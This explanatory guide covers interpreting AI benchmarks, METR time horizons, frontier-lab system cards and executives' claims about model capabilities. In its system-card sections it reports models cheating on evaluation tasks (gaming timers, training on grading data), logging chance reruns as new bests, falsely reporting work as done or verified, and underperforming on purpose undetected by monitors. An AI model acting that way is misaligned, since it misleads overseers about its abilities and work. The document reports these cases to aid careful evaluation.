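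Its worked example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. The guide considers three claims that someone might make about a model with a high score:

- It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this.
- It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences. This needs more evidence, for example from medicine or engineering and from questions without a list of answers to choose from.
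- It has general reasoning ability at graduate level. GPQA largely fails to support this, since it contains no logic puzzles or philosophy and nobody has shown that its scores track other kinds of reasoning.

The guide calls its ratings subjective, and another reader might rate the second claim more generously. Still, each claim goes further from what the model did in the test, so each needs evidence beyond the score.

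Tests closer to real work can reveal a gap of this kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, though two hold the top places on its general index of AI capabilities. The tasks and the standard both come from one employer, so the result doesn't show how the models would do in a law firm or a hospital.

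Low scores need the same care. Most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were in visual perception, so a model that miscounts mugs in a photograph may still reason well about a contract. Unless the testers designed the test to rule out a broad ability, failing one narrow task is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the most quoted measure of AI progress, and people often misunderstand it. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) to express what a model can do in units that anyone can understand.

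METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and uses an average of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks, it estimates the length instead. An AI agent then tries every task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success.

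The curve can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in early 2025, the horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out. Those two figures make b almost exactly 1. On that curve, the model would have reached 95% success only on tasks of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them well.

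A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed group.

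The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long a person would take to do the tasks. METR rejects outright the most common misreading, that a model with an eight-hour horizon can work unaided for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do every piece of office work that takes a person eight hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals that a computer can usually check, and the people it timed started without background knowledge. METR suggests thinking of the person as a new hire or a freelancer rather than an employee who knows the project.

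The estimates are also very uncertain. Understanding AI reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The best models solve nearly all the shorter tasks, so the estimate of where their success rate falls to 50% depends on the few long ones. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reported that correcting one mistake in METR's analysis had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Two of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 hours and more than 270, are above that threshold.

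METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have horizons of about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for the leading models and a doubling time of about seven months, though they thought the trend might have sped up since 2024.

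The models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So "a week's worth of human work" is too broad, because the result applies only to tasks with checkable answers, at a 50% success rate.

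Readers can put more trust in the trend than in any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a horizon of one 40-hour week would become 17 hours or 92. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could change too, but the reanalysis could not test this.

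A doubled horizon doesn't mean a model is twice as good, although Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the trend in those words. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily over most of the rest of the range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

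## Reading a system card

A developer may run dozens of tests for one kind of danger and sum them up in a single line of its system card. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for AI research. Some of the evidence supported that conclusion, some counted against it, and some played no part in the decision. Anyone relying on the conclusion needs to find out which evidence the company used.

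### The evidence behind "threshold not crossed"

A model crosses Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace.

The test scores here are inconclusive. They come from the rule-out tests mentioned earlier, so Anthropic published them only for comparison with older models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of automated research tasks and matched its scores to hours of skilled human work. On one task, making a piece of code run 300 times faster counted as 40 hours' work, and the model made it run 399 times faster. It passed the eight-hour mark on every task and the 40-hour mark on two-thirds of them.

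The model also cheated on two of the tasks in ways Anthropic had not seen in these tests before. In one, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In the other, it found the data used for grading and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs, and people checked the best scores by hand.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 members of staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it held no follow-up conversations this time. The suspicion may be right, but if a company questions only the enthusiasts, the numbers can only fall, so a fair follow-up would include the sceptics. The survey is also only loosely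 relevant to the threshold, because a model that could replace a junior researcher would still be well short of replacing the whole staff.

The deciding factor was a judgement that the model, which staff had used heavily in their daily work, did not seem close to replacing them, "especially relatively senior ones". The Responsible Scaling Officer reached this view by dealing with employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this view, because the model does very well on any task clear enough to turn into a test.

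The company described a few of the model's failures. An employee who asked for a technical tutorial found four factual errors in it, and kept finding errors after twice asking for a fact-check. In another session, the model had finished speeding up a program but ran about 160 more experiments. Most of them reran identical code to get a faster time by chance, and the model recorded one such result as a new best.

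Such examples show the kinds of mistake the model makes but not how often it makes them. In June 2026, Anthropic gave counts for its next leading model, which it released as Claude Fable 5 for the public, with extra safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. In a sample of 886 day-to-day uses, the company found 41 cases where the model stated an unchecked guess as fact and 16 where it wrongly reported work as done or verified. Outsiders can compare these counts with those in the next system card.

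### Why Anthropic did not credit AI with its faster progress

Anthropic also measured whether progress had sped up, which was the other route across the threshold. It combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model and plotted its best models' scores against time. It then fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier. A ratio of 1 would mean no change of pace, and the company got between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the series.

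The range is wide because the graph has few points and few existing benchmarks were hard enough to measure the newest model's score precisely. But every version showed progress speeding up. A steady trend would have let the company rule out a speed-up caused by AI. Instead, it had to explain the speed-up some other way, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research. Outside reviewers received more detail, but readers of the card have to trust Anthropic on this point.

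Timing was another reason. The graph covers the work that produced Mythos Preview, so any AI help in that work came from older models. This is true, but it mostly shows that the graph cannot be used to measure how much Mythos Preview would speed up the development of its successors, which nobody could yet observe.

The company also argued that large gains in people's productivity produce much smaller gains in progress. Staff in the survey described earlier felt about four times as productive with the model, but Anthropic put the gain in overall progress at less than twofold. Researchers need computing power to try out ideas at full scale, and working faster does not give them more of it. Anthropic estimated that progress would double only if productivity rose about 40-fold.

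A simple formula shows how the two figures fit together. Suppose that progress grows as researchers' output raised to a constant power e:

gain in progress = (gain in output)^e

If a 40-fold gain in output doubles progress, then 40^e = 2, so e = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then multiplies progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. This is only an illustration, since the company says only "below 2×". The result changes little if "ten times larger" is a loose estimate. A requirement of 20-fold gives about 1.4, and 80-fold gives about 1.25. But the result depends heavily on e being small. If e were 0.5, a fourfold gain in output would double progress by itself, and the model would meet that part of the threshold. Anthropic mentions its "best estimates" of this quantity but doesn't publish them, so a sceptic should ask for e before disputing the survey.

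The last reason was that early claims of major research contributions by the model had shrunk on inspection.

Anthropic's four reasons are less independent than it says, because the interviews, the productivity survey and the follow-up of early claims all rely on reports from its own staff. A blind spot shared by the staff would weaken all three. Later evidence gives the judgement some support. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. If AI had been driving a self-reinforcing speed-up, the gap should have widened. But this evidence is modest, because the ranges for the two models' scores overlap a good deal.

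Anthropic held its April conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Elsewhere in the same card, it called the change "a moderate decrease" in confidence. Both descriptions can be true, and a writer could quote either accurately, but they would make very different headlines.

### Inflation inside the lab

The early claims became inflated before anyone outside the company had heard them. An early version of Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the card came out. Within weeks, people at the company were crediting it with the major contributions described earlier, which proved smaller or different in kind when checked. Anthropic reports that in some cases it became unclear who deserved the credit once the company had pieced together the full sequence of events.

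No press officer or journalist had handled these claims, and the people who made them need not have been careless. A researcher who watches a model produce a finished result may not know that a colleague had already worked out the approach. Anthropic adds that it becomes more certain of the size of any research contribution as time passes, which would apply to human work too.

The date of such a claim therefore matters, because an executive briefed by staff in early March could have repeated the larger version in good faith. When a company announces that its model made a discovery, a reader can ask who thought of the method and whether anyone has rechecked the claim since it was first made.

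The company's own follow-up also calls for some caution, because the company had an interest in finding smaller contributions, which supported its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold. The follow-up doesn't include the number of claims or a worked example. This doesn't make the finding wrong, and the company probably would not have published it if it had wanted only to advertise.

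### Limits beside the biology and hacking results

The best-known biology figures come from the virus-protocol trial described earlier. Graders counted critical failures, errors that would each make the whole procedure fail, out of a possible 18. Anthropic reported results for three models.

| Model the group used | People | Days available | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
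| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol. The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because of the extra day or by chance, since the groups were small. This result is also a reason for caution about the gap between 6.6 and 4.3. Anthropic wrote that people with Mythos Preview did better "on average" than those with Opus 4.6, and reserved "significantly" for the comparison with people who had only the internet. A report that the new model was significantly better than the last one would claim more than Anthropic did.

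The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the scores. In April, Anthropic's higher biological threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" capable groups make new kinds of weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met it on a very literal reading, since they make almost anyone more productive. It judged Mythos Preview by the meaning it had intended, a major step up comparable to having constant access to a world-leading expert, and decided that the model fell short. It also said it would probably rewrite the threshold.

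By June the threshold was whether a model could substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold either, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. "Not crossed" appears in both cards, even though the wording of the threshold had changed and the company had become more worried. A reader comparing two cards needs the version of the safety framework that each one used.

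On hacking, the system card gives the limits alongside the results. Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small business networks with weak security from start to finish on its own. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked other protections that real networks often have. Anthropic also reports that, in a harder test, the model found no new way out of a sealed test environment that was properly set up and up to date.

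In the browser test described earlier, Anthropic ran 250 attempts from 50 different starting points, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. A high success rate therefore did not mean that Mythos Preview had found many ways to exploit the browser. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

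Anthropic kept the model from general release largely because of these abilities. It states in a footnote that no safety threshold forced the decision, which it made for reasons outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is therefore wrong to cite the restricted release as proof that the policy stopped a dangerous model.

### How "cannot rule out" becomes "can"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. Samadi (2026) explains the reasoning in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. Test results could rule a dangerous ability in, rule it out or do neither, and for Opus 4 they did neither. Anthropic had not determined that the model could give the kind of help with weapons described in the company's threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it added the protections. Samadi approves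 because the uncertainty shaped the decision instead of appearing only as a caveat at the end.

Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent product as "High" capability in biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies were using safeguards as a precaution, but the labels they chose sound like test results.

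Readers can overstate a model's abilities when they look up its label. OpenAI's framework defines High capability in biology as, roughly, the ability to give novices meaningful help towards known biological threats. A conscientious aide who reads that OpenAI treats a model as High may find this definition and write that the model can help novices make biological weapons. That sentence leaves out "treats as", so its readers won't learn that OpenAI did not know whether the model had this ability.

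Readers can misread Anthropic's label in a similar way. Since February 2026, Anthropic has used "ASL" only for sets of protections and no longer for levels of capability, so "an ASL-3 model" now describes the protections the company applies to a model rather than the model's capabilities.

The quickest thing to check in a system card is the verb. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" three models as High in biology and cybersecurity, which leaves open whether they have the ability. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports as a finding that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI had said only that Astra "may meet" that threshold. eWeek's headline that month used the word "reach", which went beyond the evidence OpenAI had made public by then, although the company later came to the same conclusion.

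Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a precaution to mean that a company found nothing. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. It said it could not be fully confident of this, but it did have evidence, because the model gave specific, usable information that could save even experts a lot of time. "Anthropic has no proof that its model is dangerous" would be accurate but badly misleading. A fair sentence would include the uncertainty, the evidence and the safeguard.

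### Whether the results support the conclusions

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publishing test results that mostly did not support the companies' conclusions, including that their models were safe enough. This is almost the reverse of the usual complaint about AI companies' claims, which is that they are hype.

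His main objection was that the companies reported strong results and then said, without explaining why, that the model lacked the dangerous ability. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on all four biology tests that OpenAI reported, and matched or beat experts on three. OpenAI did not say what result would have led it to conclude that the model had the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its level of concern and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.

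He also thought the companies were not getting the best out of their models. On part of a test of AI research skills, an older model scored 0.21 with Anthropic's set-up, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from it. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one test of this kind, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If weak elicitation was common, the companies' documents meant to warn of danger were understating what the models could do.

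He received mixed replies. One reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended the high bars, arguing that the tests required little long-term memory and no learning on the job, so a model could match experts on them and still be much less useful in real work. Anthropic made a similar point a year later, when it gave less weight to impressive test results because models tend to do worse in practice. But the same reader could not see why Anthropic had judged only one of its two models potentially dangerous. A third agreed with Stein-Perlman about hacking, saying that Sonnet 4 could already find unknown flaws in software, so testers who got poor results had failed to draw the ability out.

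The 2026 cards address part of this criticism. Anthropic stated what result it would consider notable on each biology test of Mythos Preview. For AI research, it identified which evidence had decided its conclusion and which it had set aside. For Mythos 5, Anthropic went further and listed its strongest evidence that the model had crossed the higher biological threshold, then the weaknesses that persuaded it that the model had not. Outsiders can disagree with that reasoning, which is hard when a company gives only scores and a conclusion.

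A stated threshold can still be in the wrong place. In the virology trial, the result would have been notable only if the group's average fell below 1.8 critical failures. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two, so the threshold looks as if it was set to be missed, since the average participant would have had to beat the best one. But one critical failure is enough to make the procedure fail, so even a group that averaged below 1.8 could have produced mostly useless protocols. A written exercise cannot settle whether the threshold was too strict or too lenient, because it cannot show whether people would notice and correct their errors in practice.

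Stein-Perlman complained that companies did not explain how they got from scores to conclusions. Anthropic now says that, for AI research, the scores no longer help and it relies on the judgement of people who use the model. This is more candid, but it leaves outsiders with less to check, so his objection still applies in a different form.

### When the summary and the body disagree

Most people who open a system card of several hundred pages read the summary. The summary of the 9 June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the risk from misaligned behaviour, meaning harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "low". In the body, Anthropic rated the same risk "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Anyone who quoted the summary's rating in those 16 days repeated the error, in a month when officials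 were discussing this model.

The launch announcement could have seemed to confirm the mistake, because Anthropic also used the word "low" there. But in the announcement, the word described how often the model misbehaved in an automated test. The overall risk also depends on factors such as what the model has access to and who is monitoring it.

Anthropic wrote in April that, of all the models it had released, Mythos Preview was the best aligned and also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Someone could reassure or alarm an audience by accurately quoting only one of these claims.

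Even after a correction, other parts of a summary may not match the body. The corrected June summary still describes Mythos 5's capabilities as "on the expected trendline" and leaves out a jump described in the body. There, Anthropic explains that the model, like Mythos Preview before it, was above the historical trend, and that progress was continuing at the old rate from this higher level.

It also reports that METR's testing "was consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion on AI research. The passage from METR that Anthropic quotes in the body is much more guarded. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading AI research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident. Its view that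 progress was roughly on trend drew partly on evidence from Anthropic. "Consistent with" is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

Changelogs also record corrections to results and to the model each result is attributed to. The day after the Mythos Preview card came out, Anthropic removed a quotation that had actually come from Opus 4.6. Two days after the June card, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several charts. The two forms have different safeguards, so that correction changed the "system" line of the claim record.

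Some differences between system cards are not listed in a changelog. In one task, the model has to make a small language model train faster. The April card reports an average speed-up of 51.91-fold for Mythos Preview. In the June card, Anthropic lists the previously published figure as 42.42-fold, without explaining the difference. Anthropic had also found that earlier runs used different types of processor, so it repeated the test on one fixed type and reported a new figure of 60.81-fold. Comparing the April figure with Mythos 5's 69.61-fold would therefore suggest a bigger improvement than the repeated test supports.

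OpenAI arranges its cards differently. Its card for GPT-6 Astra opens with seven numbered points under plain headings, so a busy reader can find the main findings in minutes. The drawback is that one point may qualify another. In the third, OpenAI states that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. In the fifth, OpenAI reports that Astra has become harder to monitor. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. The monitoring findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, but they still matter to anyone relying on good behaviour in tests.

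According to Samadi, Google's short card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached none of the company's critical levels, but a separate report defines those levels and explains the conclusion. A journalist with only the card has very little to check that conclusion against.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the alignment tests' limits, warning that not having observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". To avoid confusion, it also removed a chart comparing how often models reasoned about their graders. Articles from launch week predate the fuller warning, and some may still show the chart.

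## Comparing executives' statements with their companies' documents

Executives often talk about a model in the same week that their company publishes a long document about it. Readers don't need technical training to compare the two, and the document can support an executive's statements as well as contradict them.

### How to make the comparison

1. Copy the executive's exact words from the essay, transcript or recording, with the sentences on either side and any question that prompted them.
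2. Mark each statement as a report of fact, a forecast or a slogan.
3. Find the company document closest in date that deals with the same ability.
4. Fill in a claim record for each text and note which of the six changes separates them.

Sorting comes early because each kind of statement needs a different check. All three kinds appear in one paragraph of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. That is a report of fact that company records can confirm or refute now.

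Amodei also writes that if AI's "scaling laws" continue for another year or two, the world is likely to get Powerful AI. Nothing published in June 2026 could settle this forecast, so a reader can only record the condition, the latest date (June 2028) and what would count as a miss. In an earlier essay, Amodei described Powerful AI as, roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, so readers could at least recognise a miss.

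Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a slogan. Nobody can check it until someone specifies a test for it, so it is useful to ask which fact or forecast he means by it.

Shortening a quotation can turn a remark about uncertainty into a forecast. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told CNBC that "the exponential continues until it doesn't". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*, she added that the pace was not guaranteed and that the company could be wrong about it. If someone quoted only "the exponential continues", her remark would read as a forecast.

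The choice of document also matters, since companies publish essays as well as test reports. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote the company's essay *When AI builds itself*, which includes a lot of internal data. In one experiment, models were given a research session up to the point where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and suggested the next step. A separate model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The essay explains that the team deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Only a footnote adds that, at 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time. An executive who had read only the main text could quote the 64% in good faith, without knowing about the lower figure.

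### Amodei's essay and the charge that Anthropic's research contradicts it

On 11 June 2026, the news site Mashable published an article by Chris Taylor, which Creative Collaboration reprinted as *Anthropic CEO says AI growth is exponential. Anthropic research says otherwise* (2026). Taylor's main evidence was a quotation from the April system card for Mythos Preview. The quotation used an ellipsis to join the statement that the gains Anthropic could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" to the statement that "early claims of large AI-attributable wins have not held up".

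Both phrases are in the card, where they open the first and last of Anthropic's four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. Just before the first reason, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up, writing that its capability trajectory had "bent upward". Taylor left this out when citing the card as evidence against rapid growth.

In the essay, Amodei writes that the scaling laws predict an exponential increase in "general cognitive capabilities" as computing power increases, and that over a decade of evidence supports them. He doesn't write that AI caused the progress so far. He mentions AI that builds better AI only as a possibility, once as something that "may supercharge" economic growth and once in a footnote that points to *When AI builds itself*. Capabilities can grow exponentially whether humans or AI do the research, so the card wouldn't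 contradict his claim even if it showed that human researchers produced all of Anthropic's gains.

| Part | Amodei's essay | Mythos Preview card | Taylor's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AI models in general | Anthropic's best models over time | AI in general |
| Task | "General cognitive capabilities" | Hundreds of benchmarks, combined into one score | "Intelligence", a word added in brackets |
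| Conditions | More computing power; the scaling laws continue | Result varies with the choice of benchmarks and of where to split the series | Nothing |
| Comparison | AI of four years earlier | The pace of Anthropic's earlier models | Exponential growth |
| Result | "Over a decade of empirical evidence" | Faster progress, which Anthropic credits to people | Gains came from people |
| Conclusion | Powerful AI is likely within a year or two | AI has not doubled the pace of progress | The card contradicts the essay |

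The largest change concerns the cause of the speed-up. Anthropic denied one explanation for it, and Taylor presented this as a denial of the growth itself.

Taylor also quoted the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which Anthropic reported no "sustained" doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. This doesn't count against exponential growth either, because a quantity that doubles every seven months is growing exponentially even if the doubling time never shrinks. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic wrote that AI was giving its work "a meaningful acceleration", well short of a doubling and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. A reader of the article would probably conclude that Anthropic had found no acceleration.

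None of this proves that Amodei is right about the exponential, because the answer depends on the unit of measurement. Anthropic's combined score comes from a statistical method that, in its standard form, links a model's capability C to its success rate p on a test of difficulty D:

p / (1 − p) = e^(a(C − D))

Here, *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and the left-hand side is the odds of success. If C rises by the same number of points each year, the odds grow by a constant factor. If that factor is four, a model family that solves 20% of a test's problems (odds of 1 to 4) solves 50% a year later and 80% the year after that. The same progress is linear in points and exponential in odds, so a claim that AI growth is or isn't exponential is incomplete without a unit.

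Taylor had better grounds to object to how the essay uses the paper it links to. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) measured how well models predict text and found that their error falls roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Those are diminishing returns on a narrow task. To conclude that general ability rises exponentially, a reader also has to assume that companies keep multiplying their computing power and that small drops in prediction error bring large gains in what models can do. Both assumptions have largely held so far, but the paper didn't establish them, and Amodei's sentence widens the task from predicting text to thinking in general.

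Taylor didn't make that argument. The article relied instead on a 2022 warning by the researcher Gary Marcus that AI might be nearing diminishing returns, and said he had been vindicated. Marcus was writing about GPT-3 and similar models. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, and tasks that take 12 hours two years later. By June 2026, the warning looked badly wrong about the years since 2022.

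The two Anthropic texts closest to the essay describe the pace of AI progress differently. On 4 June, Clark and Favaro wrote for Anthropic that "the rate at which AI models improve is accelerating", because the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every seven. They described a lasting change of pace. The Mythos 5 card, published on 9 June, described capability as improving at "roughly a constant rate". It used the combined score and reported one jump, at Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. The measures differ, so both statements could be true, but an executive could choose whichever suited the audience and cite a company document to support it.

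The later system card for Claude Opus 5 again reports no dramatic acceleration caused by AI, but this adds little because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5.

### GPT-5 and the "unsolved" Erdős problems

Sometimes the document closest to an executive's statement comes from outside the company. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

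In the autumn of 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to search for earlier work on one of the problems, and it found a paper with the answer. According to Scientific American, he then contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

Sellke wrote publicly in October that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open", a careful wording that did not claim they were unsolved. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all "open for decades". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* sets out both wordings.

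Changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" ruled out the possibility that a solution already existed and the person keeping the list had missed it. It also narrowed the meaning of "found". Someone can find a solution by searching the literature or by working it out, but only the second is possible if the problem is unsolved. In the claim record, the task therefore changed from searching the literature to proving theorems.

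Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found references to published solutions he had not known about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

Even the correction changed a little as people repeated it. The Decoder reports that Bloom called the posts a "misinterpretation", which sounds like an honest misunderstanding. Fortune (2025) and Futurism's *Do the Math* both use "misrepresentation", a more serious charge. The columnist Parmy Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. But by Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found other people's papers, and OpenAI's staff, not the model, described the results as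 new.

The embarrassment also obscured a useful result. Searching scattered papers for a forgotten proof takes a person a long time, and by early 2026 AI tools had helped get about 100 problems reclassified as solved, mostly by finding such proofs.

AI systems have since done what Weil's post described. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 by 4 January 2026. Nobody could find an earlier proof. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading mathematics journal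 "without any hesitation".

This time OpenAI published a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on whether the proof was correct and how much it mattered. In October it had announced the results before hearing from the expert.

A system's success on selected problems doesn't show how often it succeeds. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (about 2.5%) by itself, for a few hundred dollars each. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a harder test of 68 problems that were still open in August, which Bloom chose for their difficulty and mathematical interest. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. It was therefore accurate to say both that AI can solve open Erdős problems and that it fails at nearly all the hard ones it tries on this budget. These low percentages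 don't show that the systems are weak at mathematics, since no human had solved any of the problems either.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. He added that in 12 months, or by March 2026, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

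He didn't say whose code he meant, and he didn't predict that programmers would be out of work on that date. He said people would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, and that as long as they did, AI would make them more productive.

In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had already come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Palazzolo and Drew took the opposite view in their headline, *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Both positions are possible because the forecast did not specify a company or a way of counting.

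| Whose code | What the figure counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Chief executive's rough estimate for some projects | 20–30% | April 2025 |
| Google | New code in which people accepted AI suggestions | Over 30% | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Lines merged into its main code and traced to Claude | Low single digits | Before February 2025 |
| Anthropic | The same | Over 80% | May 2026 |
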